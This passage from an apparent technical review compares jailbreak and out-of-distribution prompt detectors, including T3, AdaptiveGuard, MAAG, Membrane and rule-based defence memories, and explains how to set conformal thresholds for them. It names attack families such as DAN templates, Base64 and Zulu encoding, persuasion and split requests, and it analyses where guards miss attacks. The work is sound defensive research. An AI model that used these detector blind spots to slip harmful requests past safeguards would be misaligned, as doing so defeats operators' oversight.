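The model had also learned from jailbreaks during training. Yang and colleagues used 17,176 prompts from JailbreakV-28k, a public collection, as examples of out-of-distribution text. They added a penalty whenever the energy of an ordinary prompt rose above one limit, m_in, or the energy of a jailbreak fell below another, m_out:

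penalty = mean of max(0, E(ordinary) − m_in)² + mean of max(0, m_out − E(jailbreak))²

This penalty shapes the same internal features that the Mahalanobis detector later measures. The test attacks were therefore new only to the extent that they differed from the collection. The paper reports neither the overlap nor the recall for each attack.

Two of the ten attacks, AIM and DAN, are role-play templates that were public by 2023, so the 2024 collection may well contain them or close variants. Base64, the Caesar cipher and translation into Zulu change the text so much that a model trained on short English prompts might rate them as unfamiliar even without the extra training. The evidence is weakest for the templates written in ordinary English, where the extra training probably mattered most.

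An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the overlap matters. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The classifier then placed bottles and cans in the "anything else" category, because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

Length is another possible explanation. A jailbreak template can run to hundreds of words, but the detector learned what was normal from prompts of fewer than 100 characters. A customer's long complaint might therefore look as unfamiliar as a DAN prompt. The test included no harmless prompts in Base64, code or Zulu, so the 3.5% false alarm rate applies only to plain requests.

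### Trust The Typical

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, a system that learns only from safe prompts and flags whatever departs from them. T3 adapts *Forte* (2024), a method for detecting unusual images.

T3 starts from about 40,000 safe prompts, drawn from public collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Three encoders, which are models that produce embeddings, each convert every prompt. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around each new prompt, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. Four features describe how the new prompt relates to the reference set:

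- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one reference ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts.
- Recall is the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the new prompt's ball contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

Precision and recall mean something different here than in the AdaptiveGuard results. With three encoders, each prompt gets 12 numbers. A Gaussian mixture model or a one-class SVM learns which combinations are normal for safe prompts, and the novelty score measures how poorly a new combination fits. The check is fairly fast, taking about 60 to 156 milliseconds for batches of 8 to 64 texts on a high-end graphics processor.

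Ganguly and colleagues define the paper's main measure, FPR@95, as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. But their figures appear to be the share of harmful prompts missed when the threshold passes 95% of safe ones, which is how Li and colleagues use the term. In one T3 test, with 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, the reported 22.17% matches 133 of the toxic prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another, with 250 safe prompts and 46 attacks, the reported 4.35% matches 2 of the attacks but no whole number of the safe prompts.

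On that reading, the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each system missed while flagging 5% of safe ones. PolyGuard and DuoGuard are guard models, and Perspective API is a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. The T3 column gives results for the version that uses a one-class SVM.

| Harmful test set | T3 | PolyGuard | DuoGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
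| OffensEval (offensive language) | 2.0 | 53.2 | 75.2 | 51.7 |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5 | 22.2 | 61.7 | 10.7 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 17.2 | 54.5 | 67.4 | 14.1 |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3 | 66.5 | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 45.4 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5 | 64.5 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 87.6 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 84.3 |

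T3 does far better than the baselines on offensive language and hate speech. The paper describes its OffensEval result as a 37-fold improvement over the best baseline, but that figure comes from a comparison with DuoGuard. The improvement over Perspective API is about 26-fold, and Perspective API missed fewer toxic comments than T3 on CivilComments. On harmful requests, T3's lead is smaller in some comparisons and absent in others.

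T3's results also depend heavily on the embeddings. With a larger embedding model of 4 billion parameters, the miss rate on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to 41.1%.

Another weakness is that recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the batch. Removing these two features raised the miss rate on four test sets from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. The harmful prompts in these tests came in large groups from the same dataset, so each could have close neighbours in the batch. A prompt's ball could then be small and contain no reference prompts.

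If a batch contained a single attack among harmless prompts, the attack's nearest neighbours in the batch would all be harmless, so its ball would have to stretch to reach them and would take in similar reference prompts on the way. If the batch and the reference set come from the same harmless source, a reference prompt is just as likely to be among the nearest k as any other prompt in the batch. The attack and a harmless prompt then have the same expected recall, k ÷ n, where n is the batch size. Coverage also fails to distinguish them. Ganguly and colleagues did not test this inference from the definitions, but it suggests that T3 would perform more like the weaker version where attacks are rare.

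### Does T3 detect harm or a change of source?

In most of the tests, the safe prompts came from the same collections as T3's reference set, while the harmful prompts came from other datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain instructions written for an assistant, whereas the hate speech in Davidson comes from Twitter. A detector could separate the two by recognising tweets, whether or not they were hateful. It is reasonable to infer that this difference in source explains part of T3's success, but this has not been established.

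Several other results in the paper fit this explanation. T3 detected harmful prompts about human resources with an AUROC above 0.99, but the safe prompts were general instructions rather than harmless questions about human resources. When the known data were mathematics problems and the unfamiliar data were texts on subjects such as cooking or literature, nearly every method the researchers tried separated the two extremely well, even though a topic like cooking is harmless. In a test on the WildGuardMix dataset, they counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either harmful or adversarial, so even a harmless request written in the style of a jailbreak counted as harmful.

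Ganguly and colleagues ran one test in which both sides came from the same source, Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of paired answers that people had marked as better or worse. No method did much better than chance. They blame the collection, because many of the "safe" answers contain profanity and the two answers in a pair may differ by a single word. That objection is fair, but their appendix lists hh-rlhf as one of the sources of T3's safe reference prompts.

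OR-Bench measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that models often refuse, and it includes a separate set of toxic prompts. Both sets come from the same project, so they should differ less in style than tweets and instructions do. T3 with a Gaussian mixture model reached an AUROC of 0.91 and missed 22.2% of the toxic prompts while flagging 5% of the harmless ones. DuoGuard missed 43.5%, PolyGuard 53.2% and LlamaGuard 14.8%. The result suggests that T3 can detect more than a change of dataset.

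For this test, though, the researchers refitted T3 on 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result shows how T3 performs once an operator has collected examples of the awkward but harmless questions its users ask. It is unknown how often the general version, fitted on Alpaca and similar collections, would flag such questions.

### Do attacks have to be atypical?

T3 is based on the assumption that an adversarial prompt must depart from normal language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is plausible for ciphers and for suffixes of random characters. Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions, and it caught 44 of the 46 prompts. The safe prompts in that test all came from Dolly, so the difference in source could again have helped.

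The paper's appendix contains evidence against extending the premise to every harmful input. Six sets of harmful requests were scored by plain Mahalanobis distance from the safe prompts. On four of the sets, including AdvBench and BeaverTails, the AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.27, far below chance. In these four sets, a random harmful prompt would look more typical than a random safe prompt about three times out of four. The AUROC was 0.41 on HarmBench and 0.54 on JailbreakBench, so distance was of little use there either. These results are less surprising than they sound, because many harmful requests are short, grammatical English sentences, while the safe prompts cover a great variety of subjects and formats.

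T3 still did well on AdvBench, perhaps because its density model can flag a prompt for being too typical. In an embedding with 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every text would lie about 32 (√1,024) from the mean, give or take about 0.7. Hardly any text would lie at the mean, even though the density is highest there. A group of requests that all lie unusually close to the mean would therefore stand out, but this helps only as long as attackers' requests share that trait.

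A plain harmful request is arguably not a jailbreak, and T3 doesn't need to catch it if the main model has been reliably trained to refuse such requests and the operator uses T3 only to catch attacks on that training. But T3 can still miss attacks that use ordinary language, such as a harmful project split into several innocent-looking questions. If each question is one that a harmless user might ask, measuring its distance from normal text won't reveal the attack.

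### What a better score cannot fix

Models that estimate probability directly can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than their training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model on photographs of everyday objects, such as dogs and trucks, and found that the models rated pictures of house numbers as more likely than the training photographs.

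Li and colleagues explain why a better estimate of probability need not solve this. An operator wants to know how likely it is that an input came from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, that depends on a ratio:

P(foreign | x) ∝ p(x | foreign) ÷ p(x)

A density model estimates only the denominator. In their example, familiar data follows a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follows one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values 1 and −1 are equally probable under the familiar curve, so a density model gives them the same novelty score. But the foreign curve is about 55 times as high at 1 as at −1. A density model would also flag −3 as highly unusual, although foreign data is even less likely than familiar data to produce that value.

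To use the ratio, the operator has to know what the foreign data looks like, and with a new attack the operator doesn't know this. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory. In this theory, a task is learnable if a single method, given enough training examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in every permitted situation. In the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they conclude that detecting out-of-distribution data is learnable only under special conditions on the data and on the set of available classifiers.

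A small example, much simpler than the proofs, shows the difficulty. The familiar data is centred on 0, and the foreign data is centred on 2 in one world and on −2 in another. The training data is identical in both, so collecting more of it cannot help the operator work out which world they are in. If both kinds of data are equally common, the best rule in the first world flags everything above 1. It misses 16% of foreign data there and 99.9% in the second world. A rule that also flags everything below −1 misses about 16% in either world, but it raises the false alarm rate from 16% to 32%.

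Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because OOD detection works reasonably well in practice. Under the stricter definition of learnability, the same number of examples must be enough in every permitted case. If the number can vary from case to case, several negative results become positive. This is encouraging for research, but operators are still left unsure whether they have collected enough examples for future attacks.

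Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. A distance measures whether a model's features are unusual, and a softmax or energy score measures how well the model's labels fit, while the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different source. Their evidence comes mostly from images, but they also tested one language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on two datasets it had not learned from. The model was 96.3% accurate on data like its training data. Thresholds on its uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples in each of the other two datasets. One of these, SNLI, poses the same task as the training data, so many of its examples may not have been truly unfamiliar.

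Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. Li and colleagues estimated the best result any score could achieve using a very large vision model's features by training a separate classifier on those features, with images labelled as familiar or foreign. Its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect on a difficult set. Scores built without foreign examples did worse, because there was no way to tell which features mattered without those examples. Choosing the best features for detecting one kind of foreign image made detection of other kinds worse.

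They also question whether detection is always the right goal. When only the form of an input changes, classifying it correctly is often better than flagging the change. A guard model that handled Swahili as well as English could pass a harmless Swahili question and block a harmful one, whereas a novelty score would flag both.

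## Building a defence memory that can answer "unknown"

A search for the closest cases in a defence memory returns results even when nothing in the memory resembles the input. If the memory holds 200 past attacks and an operator searches for the five closest to a question about sheep farming, the search returns five attacks, however distant they are. To answer "unknown", the system needs a separate rule for deciding when the closest case is too distant. Distance depends on what the memory records, so an old trick applied to a new subject will be close to a stored case if the memory records tricks, but not if it records only subjects.

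### What to store

The simplest memory stores the text of past prompts with their labels and compares each new prompt's embedding with theirs. People can read and correct the entries, and recompute the embeddings if they change the embedding model. However, the embedding of a whole prompt tends to reflect its subject as well as its method, so a known jailbreak template around a new request may not match closely.

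Leng and colleagues instead store hidden states, the main model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. They use the layer at which stored attacks and stored benign prompts are least similar on average. This separates the two known groups but doesn't favour features that would distinguish an unfamiliar input from both. Li and colleagues' image classifier had the same weakness. It learned to tell cats from trucks but failed to detect dogs as new. Hidden states from one model also can't be used with another, so an operator who replaces the main model has to rebuild the store, which requires having kept the prompts.

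A memory can also hold rules. The rules in Hu and Hooi's *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describe an attack's wrapper, the structure around a harmful request, but not the request itself. In their example, the system learned a rule from a prompt that hid a question about exploiting software inside a story whose characters each write a further story. The same rule later blocked a question about teaching children to use firearms because it had the same wrapper.

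A fourth option is to store each attack together with harmless requests that resemble it. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in their system, *MEMBRANE*. Each memory entry, called a cell, lists conditions for blocking a request and conditions for allowing a similar one. To see how much the format matters, they gave the same guard model several kinds of memory. The table shows results averaged over plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

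| What the guard could consult | Harmful prompts admitted | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| No memory | 52.8% | 4.3% |
| Past prompts with verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% |
| Descriptions of attacks | 15.5% | 13.7% |
| Descriptions with conditions for allowing | 13.7% | 12.2% |
| The same, written from harmful and benign pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% |

Storing past prompts in memory helped a little. Storing descriptions of attacks prevented far more misses, but the guard then refused about three times as many benign prompts as it did with no memory. Adding a field for safe conditions barely reduced these refusals until the researchers also supplied a benign counterpart for each attack, which gave the system something to put in the field. The comparison may understate the benefit of past prompts, because the researchers stored each one with the guard's verdict, and some of those verdicts were presumably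 wrong.

### A similarity floor and a margin

Leng and colleagues call their system MAAG in the first version of their paper and IMAG in the second. The details and results here come from the first version. MAAG always returns the label of the closer average, so it labels an input benign if its similarity is 0.20 to the attack average and 0.21 to the benign average.

Two extra settings would let the lookup return "unknown". The similarity floor is the lowest similarity that counts as a match. The margin is the smallest gap between the two similarities that counts as a clear difference. The lookup then works in three steps:

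1. If both similarities are below the floor, return "unknown", because the input is unfamiliar.
2. If the gap between them is smaller than the margin, return "unknown", because the input resembles both groups about equally.
3. Otherwise, return the label with the higher similarity.

With an invented floor of 0.50 and a margin of 0.10, the results would look like this:

| Similarity to attacks | Similarity to benign prompts | Label of the closer group | Label with floor and margin |
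|---:|---:|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.21 | Benign | Unknown (unfamiliar) |
| 0.42 | 0.15 | Jailbreak | Unknown (unfamiliar) |
| 0.83 | 0.86 | Benign | Unknown (resembles both) |
| 0.78 | 0.40 | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | Benign | Benign |

The lookup should record which step produced an "unknown", because that affects whether more examples would help. An unfamiliar input becomes familiar once the operator stores a few labelled examples like it. More examples may not help with an input that resembles both groups, such as the earlier question about paracetamol. The lookup should also pass on the two similarities, because a later check could use them. For example, the second input in the table is too far from everything to count as a match, but it is clearly closer to the attacks.

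The similarities in this rule should be to individual stored cases, not to averages. Suppose the five nearest benign prompts each have a similarity of 0.35 to an input and otherwise have nothing in common. Averaging them mostly cancels the ways in which they differ from one another and keeps what they share with the input, so the similarity to their average is higher:

0.35 ÷ √(0.35² + (1 − 0.35²) ÷ 5) = 0.64

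An input whose similarity to every benign prompt is below the floor now scores above it. Averaging can also reverse the label. If the five nearest attacks are near-copies of one template, each with a similarity of 0.55, averaging leaves their score at about 0.55. MAAG's rule would then return "benign" because the benign score is 0.64, even though each of the five attacks is closer to the input than any benign prompt. This could easily happen, since jailbreak templates circulate in many near-identical copies while benign prompts vary. Scoring each group by the input's similarity to its fifth-nearest case avoids the problem.

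A floor of 0.50 is only an example. In some models, even unrelated texts have hidden states with high cosine similarity, so no input would fall below that floor. The operator has to choose the floor from similarities measured on real inputs.

### When a false "benign" reaches the next check

In MAAG, the two agents that draft and assess a reply are supposed to catch the lookup's mistakes. Both use the language model GPT-4o mini with different instructions, and both receive the lookup's label.

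Leng and colleagues tested this with an ablation, removing one part at a time. The full-system scores match the paper's results for Llama2-7B, so the test seems to cover only that base model. The table gives the share of attacks detected.

| Attack | Memory alone | Agents alone | Full system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG (optimised suffixes) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
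| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DrAttack (splitting a request into parts) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Base64 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Zulu | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The memory alone detected 0% of Base64 attacks and 3% of Zulu attacks. Its lookup has only two labels, so it must have classified nearly all of these attacks as benign. The agents alone detected 88% of Base64 attacks. Adding the memory reduced this to 60%, but it raised detection of PAIR attacks from 57% to 76%.

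A plausible explanation is that the agents treated the memory's label as evidence. The label was usually right on PAIR attacks but was a false "benign" on Base64 attacks. This is an inference from the scores, and the Zulu results don't fit it, because detection rose slightly even though the memory was nearly always wrong. However, the agents missed most Zulu attacks anyway, so a false label could not lower detection much. A direct test would be to withhold the label whenever the nearest cases fall below a similarity floor, then see whether detection of Base64 attacks returns to 88%. The floor might well catch these attacks, because their text is unusual enough that a simple perplexity filter flagged 95% of them.

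In Leng and colleagues' ablation, the agents alone caught 71% and the full system 70%, averaged over the six attacks. This doesn't support their claims that removing the memory caused a drop across the board and that both parts are indispensable. The memory could still be worth having if it reduced false alarms, but the ablation can't show that. Each F1 score is what the detection rate would give with no false alarms, which suggests that the test contained only attacks. On such a test, a check that called every prompt a jailbreak would score 1.00 throughout. The higher Base64 score without the memory could therefore partly reflect agents that were quicker to flag anything odd.

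The quality of the lookup also varies with the base model. The full system caught 92% of Zulu attacks with hidden states from Mistral-7B but 19% with those from Vicuna-7B or Llama2-7B. Both agents ran on GPT-4o mini in every case, so the difference probably comes from the hidden states. An operator who changed the main model but kept the same rules could lose most of the protection against one kind of attack.

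### Membrane's cells and its retrieval critic

In Membrane, a language model makes the final decision after reading the input and the retrieved cells. Each cell lists an attack strategy, the action requested, the kind of harm, and the conditions for blocking and for allowing an input. Cells for agents (models that use tools such as email) also describe the action and when it would be safe.

One cell came from a request that the guard had let through, which asked for the best places to sell elephant ivory in South Africa without getting caught and was presented as research to help stop poaching. The cell records the strategy as persuasion. Its rule for blocking covers requests that use an academic or similar framing to get operational detail about illegal activities. Its rule for allowing covers requests to list places where people can legally watch and photograph elephants. The allowing rule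 repeats the benign counterpart the system was given almost word for word, so the cell is little help when a real researcher asks how the ivory trade works.

The lookup has two stages. The first embeds the input and retrieves the 15 most similar cells. It scores similarity as (1 + cosine similarity) ÷ 2, so a cell with a cosine similarity of 0 still scores 0.50. A minimum score set on one scale would therefore be badly wrong on the other. In the second stage, a language model called the retrieval critic reads each candidate and marks it "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply". Its instructions are to judge by the method of attack rather than shared words, and to choose "maybe" when the evidence is incomplete.

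Those verdicts determine which cells the guard receives. If at least one cell applies, the guard gets the cells marked "applies" or "maybe". If none clearly applies but some might, it gets the five most similar cells along with the critic's verdicts. If the critic rejects every candidate, the guard gets the two most similar cells anyway. The guard then judges the input against a written safety policy, using the cells as background, and answers SAFE or UNSAFE.

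When the critic rejects every candidate, the input matches nothing in Membrane's memory. This is the "unknown" result that MAAG's lookup lacks, but Membrane doesn't report it. The guard still judges the input itself, which is much better than letting a poor match decide. However, a SAFE verdict is then based on the guard's own judgement and two cells that the critic has just rejected as irrelevant.

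The guard's results without a memory give a rough idea of how informative that verdict is. On its own, the guard admitted 52.8% of harmful prompts and 95.7% of benign ones, so a SAFE verdict multiplied the odds of harm by 0.55. With the full memory and critic, the factor was 0.12. The factor for non-matches may be somewhat higher or lower than 0.55, since the two leftover cells could make the guard more or less accurate. An operator could log the critic's verdicts and treat "SAFE, no cell applies" as a separate result.

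Membrane also has a category called OTHER for attacks that fit none of its eight fixed strategies: direct request, persuasion, role injection, payload splitting, content transformation, multi-turn priming, benign wrapper conflict and obfuscation. The model writing a cell for such an attack chooses OTHER and adds a short description. The category applies only to attacks the system has already learned from. The lookup never assigns it to a new input, so it does not flag unknown inputs. Choi and colleagues suggest creating a new category when the same description keeps recurring under OTHER.

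### How well Membrane works with a fixed memory

For their main tests, Choi and colleagues built the memory, then froze it. From HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, they used 80 requests to build the memory and 320 others to test it, each with a benign counterpart. From AgentHarm, a set of tasks for tool-using agents, they used 32 tasks for building and 176 for testing. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for every part of the system. The table gives attack success rates. On HarmBench an attack succeeds if the guard lets it through, and on AgentHarm if nothing in the system refuses the task. Retrieval-Augmented Defense (RAD) is another memory-based guard.

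| Attack | How it rewrites a request | RAD, HarmBench | Membrane, HarmBench | Membrane, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting using the target's replies | 36.9% | 16.0% | 44.3% |
| PAP | Persuasion, such as appeals to authority | 45.9% | 22.3% | 53.2% |
| TAP | A branching search over rewrites | 30.0% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| ReNeLLM | Nesting inside code, tables or stories | 11.3% | 0.3% | 11.9% |
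| FlipAttack | Reversed characters or words | 31.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | A growing library of strategies | 60.6% | 20.5% | 42.8% |

Membrane refused between 2.9% and 6.1% of benign prompts on HarmBench, close to RAD's rate, and between 7.4% and 14.0% of benign tasks on AgentHarm. It was best at stopping attacks with an obvious form, such as reversed text. It did worst on persuasion aimed at agents, where it let through 53.2% of harmful tasks (95% confidence interval about 46% to 60%).

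That figure somewhat overstates the harm. The test graded the model's descriptions of what it would do, with no real tool use, and many of the admitted answers were poor. The average harm score under persuasion, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 19.5 with Membrane and 31.4 with no defence. Other guards admitted fewer of these tasks but were barely usable. TrustAgent, for example, let through only 5.7% but also refused 85.2% of the benign tasks.

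The benign prompts on HarmBench were easy to recognise as harmless. Three of the researchers rated how harmful 100 of them looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.23. The harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard look much more suspicious. The guard refused 56.9% of them without the memory and 33.5% with it, so Membrane's conditions for allowing requests help with such prompts, although Meta's LlamaGuard-3 refused only 18.7% of them.

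Choi and colleagues built the memory from other requests rewritten by the same methods, so we can learn little about non-matches from the results in the table. They came closer to testing non-matches when they built the memory from one attack and tried it on another. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts blocked and the share of benign prompts admitted. It was 92.8% when the attack was the same and 80.8% when it was different. On AgentHarm, it fell from 79.0% to 69.5%.

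One explanation is that attacks with different names often share a strategy, so a memory of strategies leaves fewer attacks unmatched than a memory of prompts. Another is that reading about *any* attack makes a guard more suspicious in general, which benign prompts that look as ordinary as HarmBench's would hardly reveal. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

When no cell matches, the defence relies on the guard's own judgement, so the choice of guard model matters. Switching to the smaller Qwen3-4B raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 22.3% to 66.9% for PAP and from 20.5% to 85.0% for AutoDAN-Turbo. A retrieved cell helps only if the guard can apply it, and a weak guard's own judgement is less reliable when no cell applies.

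The critic makes the system slow. Membrane took an average of 12.9 seconds per prompt on the researchers' hardware, compared with 2.3 seconds without the critic. Removing the critic raised the average attack success rate on HarmBench from 9.1% to 12.7%. The faster version also passes retrieved cells straight to the guard, so it cannot detect when none of them applies, even though the rise in attack success seems small for the speed gained.

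Choi and colleagues describe Membrane as one layer among several and warn that treating a SAFE verdict as an assurance of safety is misuse. The warning applies most strongly to inputs for which the critic found nothing relevant, and operators can't identify those inputs from Membrane's current output.

### "Benign" and "other" in a memory of rules

Hu and Hooi's system has an explicit answer for attacks it can't name. Before searching for rules, a language model reads the input and a list of known wrappers, then returns one of three answers:

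- the label of a known wrapper, such as nested role-play
- "other", if it sees a wrapper that fits no label
- "benign", if it sees no wrapper

The third answer, "benign", means only that the classifier saw no wrapper. A plainly worded request for help with a crime should get this label because it has no wrapper, and the system relies on the main model to refuse it. In the tests, the models refused all such requests (an attack success rate of 0%). But a new attack also gets this label if the classifier fails to notice its wrapper. No rule then applies to the attack, and the system can't learn a new one from it, even if a later check finds that the main model's response was harmful. A label such as "no wrapper seen" would be more accurate and would make this gap easier to spot.

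When an input is labelled "other", the system looks for up to two existing rules that describe a similar method, first by asking a language model and then by comparing keywords. If it finds any, another step chooses between a firm refusal, a softer one and an ordinary reply. If it finds none, it allows the request by default, so it can recognise an attack of an unknown kind and still answer it normally.

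After the main model has answered, a judge scores the answer for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more and the input was not labelled "benign", the system creates a new rule. In the published algorithm, the system still returns the harmful answer to the user, and the new rule applies only to later attacks. A simple improvement would be to withhold answers that the judge scores as harmful, although users would then have to wait for the judge.

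With the rules it learned, the system reduced attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B from 14.6–57.0% to 0.4–3.5%, as scored by a separate model. All four test attacks have a conspicuous structure, such as nested stories, program code or reversed text. Two of them, ReNeLLM and FlipAttack, are also the two that Membrane blocked almost completely on HarmBench. Hu and Hooi did not test any attack like PAP, which uses ordinary persuasive language. A classifier that looks for conspicuous structure seems most likely to mislabel attacks of this kind as "benign".

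### Treating a non-match as provisional

Some memories contain only unsafe material. Choi and colleagues say this of RAD and of JailDAM, a detector for models that take images as well as text. An input that matches nothing in such a memory could be an everyday question or a new attack, and a later step has to determine which. RAD makes eleven language model calls in sequence for each input, compared with Membrane's two. For the search itself to identify an input as benign, an operator has to store benign examples too.

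What the system records after a non-match also matters. *AgentAntibody* (2026), which describes a memory for defending agents against prompt injection, treats an unmatched action as benign only under its current memory. The non-match does not change the memory, but if the user later marks the action as a successful attack, the system creates a new entry. A memory with a benign bank could easily make the mistake of storing every unmatched input there as ordinary use. A missed attack would then make the next one like it look familiar and safe.

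The table compares what the systems do when an input matches nothing, with the floor-and-margin rule for contrast.

| System | Result of the lookup | What happens to the input |
|---|---|---|
| MAAG (Leng and colleagues) | "Jailbreak" or "benign", whichever average is closer | Two agents draft and assess a reply with that label in view |
| Membrane (Choi and colleagues) | The two most similar cells, although the critic has rejected them | The guard judges the input and answers SAFE or UNSAFE |
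| Rule memory (Hu and Hooi), no wrapper seen | "Benign" | The main model answers with no rule applied |
| Rule memory (Hu and Hooi), unlabelled wrapper seen | "Other", then a search for similar rules | The main model answers normally unless a similar rule leads to a refusal |
| *AgentAntibody* | No match, benign only under the current memory | The system allows the action and leaves the memory unchanged |
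| Lookup with a floor and a margin | "Unknown", with the reason and both similarities | The operator's policy decides |

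## Setting the threshold and deciding what happens to an unfamiliar input

An operator has to decide how high a novelty score must be before an input counts as unfamiliar, and what the system does with unfamiliar inputs. Each decision affects the other. Flagging 5% of harmless inputs may be acceptable if each one only gets a second check lasting a fraction of a second, but not if the system blocks everything it flags.

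### A threshold from benign examples

An operator can set a threshold without having seen any attacks. The method, conformal calibration, needs a set of n benign inputs that played no part in building the detector. The system scores these inputs and then gives each new input x a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the operator has 999 calibration inputs and wants to flag at most 1% of benign traffic. The system flags an input if its p-value is 0.01 or lower. If 9 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 and the system flags the input. If 10 are, the p-value is 0.011 and the input passes. The system therefore flags any input that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score.

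The method works because a new benign input comes from the same source as the other 999. Its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being in the top ten. This holds however the scores are distributed, and tied scores make the rule more cautious.

With n calibration inputs, the p-value can never be lower than 1 ÷ (n + 1). With 50, the minimum is about 0.02, so a system with a 1% target would never flag anything. A 1% target needs at least 99 inputs, and a 0.05% target needs at least 1,999.

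Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, fit the detector on one part of the benign data and calibrate it on the rest. Yang and colleagues instead set AdaptiveGuard's threshold using its training scores. The threshold was meant to flag at most 1% of ordinary prompts but flagged 3.5%, probably in part because a detector tends to score the examples it was trained on as more familiar than new ones.

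The 1% figure is also an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. With 999 inputs, any one operator's actual false alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and it will exceed 1% almost half the time. An operator who wants more assurance can use the fifth-highest calibration score as the threshold instead of the tenth. This gives about 97% confidence that the rate is at most 1%, but the detector will miss more attacks.

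Conformal thresholds are less useful when scores are coarse. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, asked two older language models to rate emails for phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so the possible thresholds were far apart. With a 1% target for legitimate emails flagged, a conventionally tuned threshold on Claude's scores flagged 4.0% of them and caught 93.8% of phishing and spam. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8% and caught 87.5%. Switching to a conformal threshold cut GPT-4o's detection from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three separate ratings from GPT-4o produced finer scores, and detection with a conformal threshold was then 73.2%.

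The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that gave every input a random score would still meet the 1% target but would catch only 1% of attacks.

### When benign traffic changes

The guarantee holds only while new benign inputs resemble the calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions, with a target of 5% false alarms. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The detector that compares prompts with 1,600 references flagged 11.6% of these prompts on Llama-3, 23.6% on Llama-2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. These false alarm rates are about two to five times the target.

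A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* describes a filter for AI agents that evaluates replies by their similarity to other text.

 

The threshold in this 2026 paper flagged none of the 192 legitimate calibration replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. On new legitimate tasks, it flagged 7.8% of Luna's replies and 35.9% of Sol's. Raising the threshold had also cut the number of Luna's 19 bad replies that the filter caught from 11 to 1. The new tasks differed in both request templates and source formats, so it is unclear which change caused the false alarms.

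According to Bista and colleagues, the false alarm rate can rise by at most the size of the shift in benign traffic. If 5% of benign inputs are now of a kind missing from the calibration set, the detector might flag all of them, and a 1% false alarm rate could rise to about 6%.

The operator can remedy this by recalibrating on recent traffic, but the examples shouldn't come only from inputs that the filter passed. That sample would be missing the highest-scoring benign inputs, so the new threshold would be too low and the filter would raise more false alarms than the operator intended.

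### Why most alarms are false

A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of benign inputs would score at least as high as the input in question. It does not mean that the input is 99% likely to be an attack, because that probability also depends on the base rate, which is how common attacks are.

Nearly all the alarms in AdaptiveGuard's test were correct, but more than half the prompts were jailbreaks. The table applies the detector's 95.5% detection rate to a hypothetical 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar attacks. The first row uses its 3.5% false alarm rate, and the other rows show the results if that rate were lower.

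| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.5% | 955 | 34,965 | 2.7% |
| 1% | 955 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
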